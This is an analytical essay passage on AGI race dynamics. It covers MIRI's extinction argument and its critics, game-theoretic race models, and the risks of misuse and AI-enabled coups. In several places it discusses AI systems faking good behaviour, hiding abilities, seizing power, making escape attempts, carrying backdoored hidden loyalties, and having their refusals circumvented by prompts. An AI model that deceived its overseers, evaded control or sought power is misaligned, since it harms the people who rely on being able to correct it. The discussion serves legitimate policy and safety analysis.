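Beating a worse rival would then gain nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did. Yudkowsky and Soares would keep the payoff of 3 for each state if neither races, but give both states 0 if either races to the end. If the rival holds back, a state now gets 3 by holding back and 0 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets 0 either way. Racing is therefore never better and sometimes much worse, so the game is no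 longer a prisoner's dilemma.

However, the incentive to race disappears only for states that accept the new numbers. A government that still thinks it would gain by winning will race, and the other side's restraint will not prevent the catastrophe. MIRI makes the same point about companies: a cautious project may halt voluntarily, but that doesn't stop incautious ones from going ahead. At most, the others might progress a little more slowly without its competition. The only useful thing a developer can still do is refuse to build superintelligence, and this averts the catastrophe only if everyone else refuses too. This is why MIRI wants a worldwide ban rather than more responsible companies, and why it regards world leaders' failure to see the danger as the main obstacle to stopping.

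### How certain failure has to be

Who builds AGI first can matter even if alignment is hard. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively soon. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, and one has a 99% chance of losing control while the other has an 81% chance. The overall risk is then 90%, but humanity is nineteen times as likely to survive if the second developer wins. The choice between developers is unimportant only if the better one is also almost certain to fail, or if no amount of care could change the risk, even if it were 50%. But when people solve a problem half the time, well-prepared people usually solve it more often.

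Critics have mostly attacked this near-certainty. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98% likely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, listed many objections in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), three years before the book appeared. He shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm and thinks AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he also thinks society has spent so little effort on alignment that we mostly don't know how hard it is. He considers MIRI's own failures weak evidence of the difficulty, because MIRI could probably not solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

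Defenders of the book sometimes reply that near-certainty isn't necessary. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that nobody can be more than 90% confident in everything that would have to go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance that a race to superintelligence ruins the world. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that the book does not argue for a 10% chance, and he is right that the difference matters. A 10% risk of extinction might well justify stopping, but it is an average, so one developer's risk could be 2% and another's 18%. Anyone who uses this defense keeps the book's case for a ban but gives up its claim that good and bad builders are alike.

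### Whether training can shape goals

The main evidence offered for the first step is human evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to leave as many descendants as possible, but when sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of children, most "reacted with a yawn". Humans had acquired drives that led to reproduction in their old environment, and they kept following those drives when the environment changed, even where doing so no longer led to reproduction.

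Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train, as breeders do. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably turn out that way across the whole present range of human ability. If the smartest of these friendly humans then took over the breeding, the process might not break down until far beyond that range. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (gradient descent is the usual method for adjusting a neural network) makes a similar objection to the book's fourth chapter.

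The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds another difference in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, his critique of the book. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model learns from human writing very early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, so training can give it goals based on those concepts. Carlsmith concedes that a system can know what honesty is without being honest. In the supplement's answer about human training data, the authors allow that human concepts might get tangled up in an AI's drives, but they do not think the result would contain what people need.

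If training resembles breeding, the fifth step is also in doubt. Different breeders have produced guard dogs and lapdogs from the same ancestors, so a breeder's intentions clearly affect how the animal turns out. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that intentions stop having this effect above some level of ability, and that superintelligence is above that level. Christiano guesses that such a level exists, so the disagreement is partly about how far away it is.

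### Whether partial alignment would be enough

The second step assumes that nearly right goals are almost as dangerous as completely wrong ones. Yudkowsky once illustrated this with a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It would give us the best possible day and then repeat it forever. The authors don't expect this outcome, because engineers who could get that close to human values could probably prevent the mistake.

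*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* answers, "Not in the way that matters." Its example is an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for it. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might preserve humans in an edited form that it liked better, as many conservationists would happily edit the mosquito. The paper argues that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, though it doesn't say that nobody could hit it.

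Carlsmith accepts nearly all of this for an AI that pursues its own vision of the future as hard as it can, but he doesn't want anyone to build one. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, such as deceiving their operators or resisting shutdown. A person can refuse to lie without agreeing with you about what the world should look like in a thousand years, because he only has to check whether what he is about to say is a lie. This kind of refusal can tolerate some error, just as image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they sometimes make mistakes no human would make.

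According to Carlsmith, whether an AI tries to seize power depends on four things: how content it is with its best honest option, how strongly it objects to the means of taking over, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power. Yudkowsky and Soares focus mainly on the desire for power, because they assume a superintelligence could take over so easily that even a slight desire would be enough to make it try. In a system of intermediate ability with few ways to escape, the other three might easily outweigh that desire. Carlsmith hopes to use such systems for the research needed to align their successors.

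The authors reply that an AI which lets humans correct it has "a certain sort of injury to its steering abilities", and that the injury will be hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously, because an AI that has an ambitious goal but will not lie may look for a way to take over without lying. He thinks relying on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down power is extremely dangerous, and he wants to get out of that situation as quickly as possible. (He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, and said that he spoke only for himself.) His proposal is therefore a much better answer to the book for the systems that come just before superintelligence than for superintelligence itself. If it works, the builder's aims matter again, because somebody has to give the AI its instructions.

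### Whether success with weak systems carries over

The most important dispute concerns the third and fourth steps. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, and that they can learn nothing about it from earlier failures. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second. Researchers can create alignment failures on a small scale and see what fixes them. They can try to understand a network's inner workings and find out where their understanding falls short. They can also study how a system might fake good behaviour before any system can do so well enough to be dangerous.

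Christiano also doubts that there will be a sudden jump in ability. Developers train their systems continuously as ability increases, so a method that works on a weak system never has to transfer directly to an overwhelmingly powerful one. An AI that hid its abilities and waited for its chance would do badly in training, which rewards impressive work. People will therefore see an AI design something slightly less impressive before any AI can design machines that would let it overpower humanity. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they should be able to speed up alignment research too. Researchers would have to check this work, but Christiano points out that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one.

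*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes a related complaint about how the book divides history into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. If nothing learned before counts as evidence about what happens after, no experimental success could change the minds of the book's authors, a view the essay calls "anti empirical". The experiments have been somewhat encouraging. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AIs under control, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic methods for supervising stronger systems with weaker ones had worked better than he expected.

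A serious reply is that developers can never fully test a method under the conditions that matter, however many experiments they carry out, because a full test requires an AI that really could take over. MIRI compares this to judging whether a politician will abuse power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. In the passage quoted in the discussion of the *Non-review*, the supplement refers people who find this unscientific to the designers of space probes. Adler takes up that comparison in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that designers can only approximate the conditions in the atmosphere of Mars until a craft enters it, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its designers had not anticipated those conditions perfectly. But he also notes that rocket scientists have precise engineering to rely on. A first attempt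 can succeed without a full test if the theory is good enough, so this argument depends on the fourth step, and on whether experiments on weaker AIs can supply the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares think experiments mostly produce measurements that nobody can interpret. Their example in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* is the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the hull with sensors and told critics that these would reveal any weakness in time. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, then in June 2023 the vessel imploded, killing everyone aboard. With AI, there may be no warning as obvious as the bang. *Will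 there be warning shots?* argues that each escape attempt may be only slightly more competent than the last, so none of them is news until one succeeds.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* extends the reply to the hope that AIs will do the research. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, the solution would come from AI assistants whose properties nobody knows in advance, and the more work people hand over to them, the harder it becomes to tell whether the work is any good. This directly answers Christiano's point about checking. He is surely right about most engineering, where people eventually see a bad design fail, but it is less clear that he is right about a design whose only decisive test would kill everyone if the design failed.

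How much this matters depends partly on the speed of takeoff. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that MIRI's case relies on a very fast takeoff, and suggested that people might work with AGIs of roughly human ability for three years. Observing such systems for that long would considerably shorten the final leap, though it would not remove it. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained more generally that the book does not fully explain some of its premises.

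### Whether care changes the odds

Christiano is as pessimistic as his opponents about developers' incentives. He argues that developers can probably make valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but leaves the scientific problem much the same. This implies almost the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares conclude about whether it matters who builds AGI first. If neither customers nor failures force developers to do alignment research, only those that choose to do it will, so a developer's character matters more than it would in an ordinary industry.

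MIRI answers that the companies' care is mostly talk. In July 2023 OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligence and announced a team to find one. Ten months later it disbanded the team, after resignations by researchers who accused the company of cutting corners. This is good evidence that one developer was less careful than it claimed, but the argument needs evidence that even a careful developer would have failed, and this episode doesn't provide it.

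The story of the *Titan* raises a similar difficulty for the argument that good intentions cannot help. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told his superiors that the design was unsafe and that the sensors would not give enough warning. He refused to authorise dives with people aboard without a scan of the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. If he had been in charge, the passengers would probably have lived, so in this case it mattered a great deal who was running the project. A defender of the argument could fairly answer that Lochridge knew what to scan for, while a careful AI developer does not and can only refuse to build AGI. Lochridge's refusal would have been enough to save OceanGate's passengers, but an AI company that refuses to build AGI is still in danger if a competitor builds it.

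## The case that the race makes the danger, whoever wins

Yudkowsky and Soares think no amount of care would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A third group thinks care might well prevent one, but that developers won't take enough care while each is trying to finish first. If this group is right, most of the danger comes from the race, and replacing one developer with a better one does little to reduce it.

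### A race in which nobody is reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put this argument in mathematical form before OpenAI existed. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

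The maximum µ determines how much talent matters compared with cutting safety. If µ is 10, teams often differ in talent by several points, while a team that drops every precaution gains only one. If µ is 0.1, a modest cut in safety outweighs any difference in talent.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The American in the earlier example who rated a controlled Chinese AGI at 90 out of 100 has an enmity of 0.1, and the one who rated it at 0 has an enmity of 1.

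Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Whenever this turns a rival's victory into its own, its expected payoff goes up from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se, so the benefit of the cut is εse/µ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

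se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

Let µ be the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, e the enmity between teams, and n the number of teams. If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). When µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e is 0.5 and µ is still 1, the risk with two teams is zero.

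The two teams accept a 50% risk even though they know exactly how dangerous their choices are, because each can gain by cutting safety when the other doesn't. If both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowered its safety to about 0.82 while its rival stayed at 1 would win two races out of three, raising its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival has the same reason to cut, and the cuts continue until both are at 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but half of the victories are disasters, so the expected payoff is only 0.25. As in any prisoner's dilemma, both would have done better if neither had cut. Since both teams make the same cuts, the more capable one still finishes first, just as it would have if both had been completely safe.

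### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then considered teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can therefore take precautions and still compete, while weak teams take more risk.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is Δ/e or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of catastrophe. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6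 and runs a 40% risk. If the teams are tied, they take no precautions.

The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

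A race is always safest when developers don't know where they or their rivals stand. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores whenever they release a model, so their rivals have a fair idea of where they stand, although unreleased models remain secret.

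More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

### How the wish for a good winner adds to the danger

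The teams in this model cut their precautions because each cares who wins, though none is malicious or as heedless as Alexander's Dr. Amoral. If e were 0, no team would have a reason to cut its precautions while the others were completely safe.

A team may have good reason for enmity, for example if a rival really would set up a permanent dictatorship. But a correct belief about a rival's aims lowers safety just as much as a false one, so the argument from aims can be right about the rival and still make a disaster more likely once both sides act on it. In the first two rows of the table, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk in every column.

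The model supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead allows more care, since the leader's safety is Δ/e, the size of its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. But he wanted the lead because he thought a Chinese victory would be intolerable. If China feels the same way about an American victory, e is large and a given lead provides less safety.

A developer's aims can also matter before anyone wins, because its rivals' enmity depends on what they expect it to do if it wins. If they trust it to share the benefits, they have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits with any country that supports his coalition might reduce enmity, while his plan to keep chips from the coalition's adversaries would probably increase it.

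Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. In their simplest formula, halving every team's enmity lowers the risk of catastrophe as much as halving the number of teams. With five teams at an enmity of 1, removing one team lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, while halving the enmity lowers it to 60%.

"Racing to the Precipice" leaves out enmities above 1, which would mean that a team preferred a disaster to its rival's success. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed such a preference, and anyone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction has a similar attitude towards AGI. Extending the formula to an enmity of 2 gives a 75% risk for two ignorant teams. Showing such people that the race could kill everyone might not persuade them to leave it, because extinction is not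 the outcome they fear most.

### What later models change

Real developers differ from these teams in important ways. Some are more careful than others or would use AGI better, but in the model every team has the same enmity and the same dislike of disaster. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, while a real company could become more careful as the danger approached. The team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part in the outcome.

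*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to a race between two states. The race's decisiveness, m, is how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state that is 0.1 ahead after subtracting its precautions wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, and 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the state that is ahead always wins.

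Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In a less decisive race, a state has little reason to give up safety because doing so hardly improves its chances. Luck also changes the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues had found that when enmity is high and capability matters a lot, teams are in more danger if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found this only when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6. In less decisive races openness was safer, because a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

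They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles without proving that he had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a country speeds up when it wrongly thinks it is losing, but weaker evidence on whether it becomes less careful.

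The atomic bomb is a closer comparison. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. As success became more certain, the United States spent far more on the bomb and relatively less on safety. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable but still worried, and the United States went ahead with the first test anyway. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war, so competition was not the only reason for those risks.

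If AGI development follows the same pattern, a developer's caution while AGI is still far off is weak evidence of how the developer will behave when AGI is close and a small advantage might decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered states that differ in how averse they are to disaster, assuming that democracies are more averse than autocracies. Under this assumption, a democracy takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy, because the autocracy cuts corners. This partly supports the view that developers' characters matter, since races between careful states are safer. But the loser's character matters too, because a careless loser makes even a careful winner less careful.

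The loser affects the risk more directly if its own tests could cause a disaster before anyone wins. When the outcome depends equally on both states' precautions, each has less reason to be careful, because it gets less of the benefit of its own care. At maximum enmity, if neither state knows its own capability, each may choose as little as half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted.

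*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race with repeated moves. In each period, a state can use a new technology immediately or wait until it understands the technology better. It can also use a weaker version, which is less likely to win the race but less likely to cause a disaster. Both states learn over time, partly by luck, so the one that is behind may catch up.

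In this model, a close race is not always the most dangerous. If enmity is moderate or the state that is behind is weak, that state usually waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state behind still has a real chance, it gambles, and the danger falls when it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a short cut. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) later pointed in the same direction. A good developer's lead may therefore not make a race safe, because it can make a hostile rival more desperate.

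Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version they can if each use has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Just above 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind holds back. A small safety improvement that lowers the chance from just above 17% to just below it makes a disaster more likely, because that state stops holding back. But larger improvements reduce the danger once the technology is safe enough. The finding weakens the hope that publishing methods for controlling AI would make even Dr. Amoral's AI safer, since he might use them as a reason to build something more powerful.

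More recent models differ on whether a greater danger would make developers stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not halt the race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by contrast, companies that face a high risk relative to their profits would each prefer to stop if and only if their rivals did. When they can't observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives governments a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and allows for a government that considers an uncontrolled superintelligence worse than domination by a rival. Such a government has an enmity below 1, so it could gain from a pause that its rival joins.

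### Time to study and the ability to stop

Racing can also make safety research less useful. In Carlsmith's simple picture of AI development, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The developer avoids losing control as long as its frontier stays within its safety range. Alignment research extends the range, and tests help the developer see how close the frontier is to the range's limit. If the frontier is about to exceed that limit, the developer needs what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to hold back until the range has grown.

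He compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Alignment research is a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, and testing is a weak flashlight that helps the explorers find it. But the explorers also have to be able to stand still while the lamp melts the slime.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing undermines the research that is supposed to make it safe. Much of that research involves looking for danger, such as testing whether a model can deceive people or auditing it for hidden goals. A developer that can't stop gains little from learning that its next system is dangerous. Methods for containing an untrustworthy AI have a similar weakness. Most researchers admit that these methods work only up to a certain level of capability, so developers would have to stop before reaching it.

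Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems and use it for safety work before the next one replaces it. Suppose the upper edge of the safety range starts two levels above the frontier and rises one level a year. A frontier that also advances one level a year will never reach that edge, but one that advances two levels a year will reach it in two years.

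Advocates of speed, who expect stronger systems to help alignment research, would reply that the safety range would grow faster too. Racing would add no danger if researchers learned a fixed amount from each generation, however briefly they had it, but that seems unlikely because experiments take time and people have to check any work that AI systems do. Carlsmith has high hopes for automated alignment research but still thinks it matters how much time the AIs have to do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fierce competition would tempt developers to put most of their staff and AI systems to work on capabilities instead.

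Better AI will do little to speed up some other precautions. A legislature needs time to debate a law, and rivals need time to negotiate an agreement that would remove the loser's reason to start a war. A race also rewards secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to judge what developers are doing. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to weaken both regulation and developers' own safety practices.

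The danger may also continue after somebody wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a more powerful successor to a safe first AGI might be unsafe. If each of five successive generations carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 41%, so a winner that kept racing could lose control long after its victory.

### If the careful team withdraws

The obvious objection is that a careful team that leaves the race leaves it to worse ones. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a two-country example that shows why this is hard to dismiss. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. On these invented numbers, having the better winner lowers the risk by ten percentage points, while avoiding the rush lowers it by at least forty. But if your rival is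 certain to rush, the larger reduction is out of reach, and the ten-point reduction is a good reason to rush too.

In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's withdrawal always lowers the risk. When one of three ignorant teams leaves, with µ and e at 1, the risk falls from 67% to 50%. But the teams are all alike, so this version doesn't show what happens when the most careful one leaves.

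Whether withdrawing from the race would reduce the risk depends on how much of the rival's carelessness is due to its character and how much to competition. Suppose that both of Carlsmith's countries rush and are equally likely to finish first, so that the overall risk is 55%. If your country withdrew and the rival kept rushing, the risk would rise to 60%. If the rival relaxed enough to bring its own risk below 55%, your withdrawal would make the world safer, even though the more careful country had given up. Dr. Amoral would probably not relax, because he never worried about control in the first place, but a government might if it was rushing mainly out of fear of your country.

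The effect of leaving a race also depends on the number of competitors. If there are only two, a company that leaves may end the race, but if there are five, the other four keep competing and the company loses whatever influence it had as a leading developer. This makes the objection more convincing for a company such as Anthropic than for one of two rival superpowers.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, distinguishes "dropping out of the race" from "burning a lead", which Aschenbrenner called cashing one in. A lead may not give a developer much time if everyone is hurrying to get one. A developer that drops out falls behind, but it can take longer and can still publish safety research. Carlsmith mentions several reasons a developer might drop out even if the others carry on: it hopes to reduce the pressure on them a little, it wants to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position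 would follow, or it simply refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will.

The objection gives a careful team a reason to stay in the race, but not to go as fast as it can. A team that stays can still share its safety methods and avoid giving its rivals more reason to fear its victory. It can also support rules that slow everybody down, so that no team has to choose between racing and withdrawing. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such rules for companies within one country, where a government can enforce them, than for countries, which have no government above them.

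## The case that controllable AGI is dangerous in anyone's hands

A fourth group thinks AGI would be dangerous even if developers escaped the race, or won it with enough care, and built a system that did exactly what they wanted. Alexander would count that as a success, even with Dr. Evil in charge. In this group's view, loss of control would be much less likely, but the danger would come from the few people who command the AGI. They would have more power than anyone has ever had, and nobody else could take it away from them.

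The argument from aims also begins with the power of whoever controls AGI, but the people who make it would trust someone with that power, usually themselves or their own country. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), who also criticize the case for racing, conclude in *Misalignment or misuse?* that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

### Why better alignment can make misuse easier

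A would-be dictator needs an AGI that will carry out a long series of steps, such as identifying his opponents, disabling the army and keeping the plan secret. A misaligned AGI might abandon the plan halfway or follow one of its own, and alignment removes this obstacle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity, while an aligned one could help some people disempower the rest.

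The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks that alignment increases the risk of misuse by definition, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the AGI's alignment target, meaning whom it is aligned with. If the target is a company's board, the AGI gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and there is no limit to how badly it might treat other people on the board's behalf. If the target is everyone whose interests matter morally, the AGI takes all of their interests into account, so alignment doesn't have to increase the risk of misuse.

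Controllability comes in degrees. An AGI might share enough human goals to leave humanity in charge but not be obedient enough to carry out a coup. In the worst case, an AGI would obey well enough to help with one catastrophic attack and later seize power anyway.

Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned AGI has goals that match its target's current goals, while a dynamically aligned AGI updates its goals as its target's change. Only a dynamically aligned AGI would keep helping an owner who becomes more ambitious. However, people also change their minds for good reasons, and a statically aligned AGI would then be misaligned because it would still pursue their old goals.

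In principle, then, developers could reduce one risk without increasing the other, but whether they do depends on their methods. Most companies rely on learning from feedback. People, or another AI system, compare a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. Companies usually want answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but a more helpful and honest model is also a better assistant for someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness is supposed to make the model refuse to help with attacks, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and a tiny amount of further training can remove them. The Anthropic researchers who developed constitutional AI, in which an AI provides the feedback, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

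In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert that pattern to make the model more honest. They can use the same procedure to make it more deceptive or more inclined to seek power. Corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction, has a similar drawback, because people who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

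Robustness research mostly avoids this problem. Its goal is to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual inputs, including prompts designed to trick it, and it doesn't directly give anyone a new way to set the system's goals. But if a perfectly robust AGI's goals turned out to be wrong, nobody could redirect it.

An AGI with the goal of preventing its own misuse would probably succeed, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But few customers want an assistant that resists them. Such an AGI would also need goals that its owner could not easily change, which people who worry about loss of control are trying to avoid.

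Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few methods, do not estimate how much these methods increase the risk, and call their conclusion speculative. Still, a method for deciding what a system will do seems very likely to help someone with bad aims. Developers are in the best position to misuse a model because they can retrain it, while an outsider has to trick it or steal it. A government could also force developers to retrain a model.

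A person could accept the tradeoff and conclude that it is more important than ever for a good developer to win. Showing that an AGI would be dangerous in *anyone's* hands also requires a reason why a decent company or a democratic state would be dangerous with it.

### Taking power without helpers

Aschenbrenner feared that a Chinese dictator with robot soldiers would no longer depend on human ones. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this concern to small groups in any country, including the leaders of AI companies.

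A coup normally needs many people to arrest the ministers, occupy the television stations and keep the power plants running, and any of them can refuse, leak the plan or stay at home. AI labour removes the need for their cooperation.

The systems may also have hidden loyalties. A few engineers could train a model to serve one person while it behaves normally with everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention research on backdoors, hidden weaknesses that someone can put into a model during training and use later to control it. An army might test such a model, install it in thousands of machines and discover during a crisis that the machines all obey someone else. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to models that the original engineers never worked on.

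A small group might not have to hide anything if it alone could use the strongest systems. A company always has its newest model before its customers do. During an intelligence explosion, a few months of private use might give a handful of people better strategic advice and more skilful hacking than the rest of the country had. Aschenbrenner's plan to put the leading laboratories under one authority would also give the people in charge a longer lead over other Americans.

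A company's good reputation offers limited protection, because a coup needs only a few of its members. Suppose twenty people at an admirable company can each give its strongest system secret instructions, and each has a 1% chance of trying to seize power. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tries is 18%. The same calculation applies to twenty officials in a democratic government's classified programme.

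What these people say before they have AGI is weak evidence of what they would do with it. Someone who wants power has as much reason to promise restraint as someone who doesn't. Even someone who promises sincerely still needs employees, customers and allies, and so has practical reasons to behave well. An AGI that made all of them unnecessary would remove those reasons. Brockman and Sutskever suspected in 2017 that Musk's intentions would change in this way as AGI came closer. The people who make the promise may also no longer be in charge when their company reaches AGI first, because a board can dismiss them and a government can take over their project.

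### What a victory would do to a democracy

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a similar argument against the claim that democracies must win the race. It adopts, without defending, the assumption of people who want to race that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. It argues that if a system could defeat the armies of other great powers, it could also defeat any opposition at home. The company, project leader or part of the national security establishment that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and a successful coup would become far more likely.

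Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States kept its liberal and democratic character, but they doubt that it would. Republican government developed to limit power, and they find it hard to believe that anyone could effectively limit a power this great. If nobody could, the best remaining possibility would be "enlightened despotism". Racing adds to the danger because the winner would have to develop the system quickly and in secret, without giving the public a say.

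If they are right, winning the race to AGI is worth less than its advocates think. The American described earlier scored a controlled American AGI at 100 and a controlled Chinese one at 0. If there is a 40% chance that an American victory ends in dictatorship, and he thinks an American dictator would be no better than a Chinese one, he should lower his score for the American AGI to 60.

Defenders of the democratic case can reply that constitutional states are fundamentally different from dictatorships. In China one party already controls the army, the courts and the press, so an AGI would go straight to people who face no organised opposition. An American who wanted to rule alone would first have to get past Congress, the courts, state governments, journalists and rival companies, and officials would have lawful grounds for refusing to help him. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an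 American group that Katzke and Futerman quote, points out that the founders divided power among three branches because they feared concentrating it in one institution or person.

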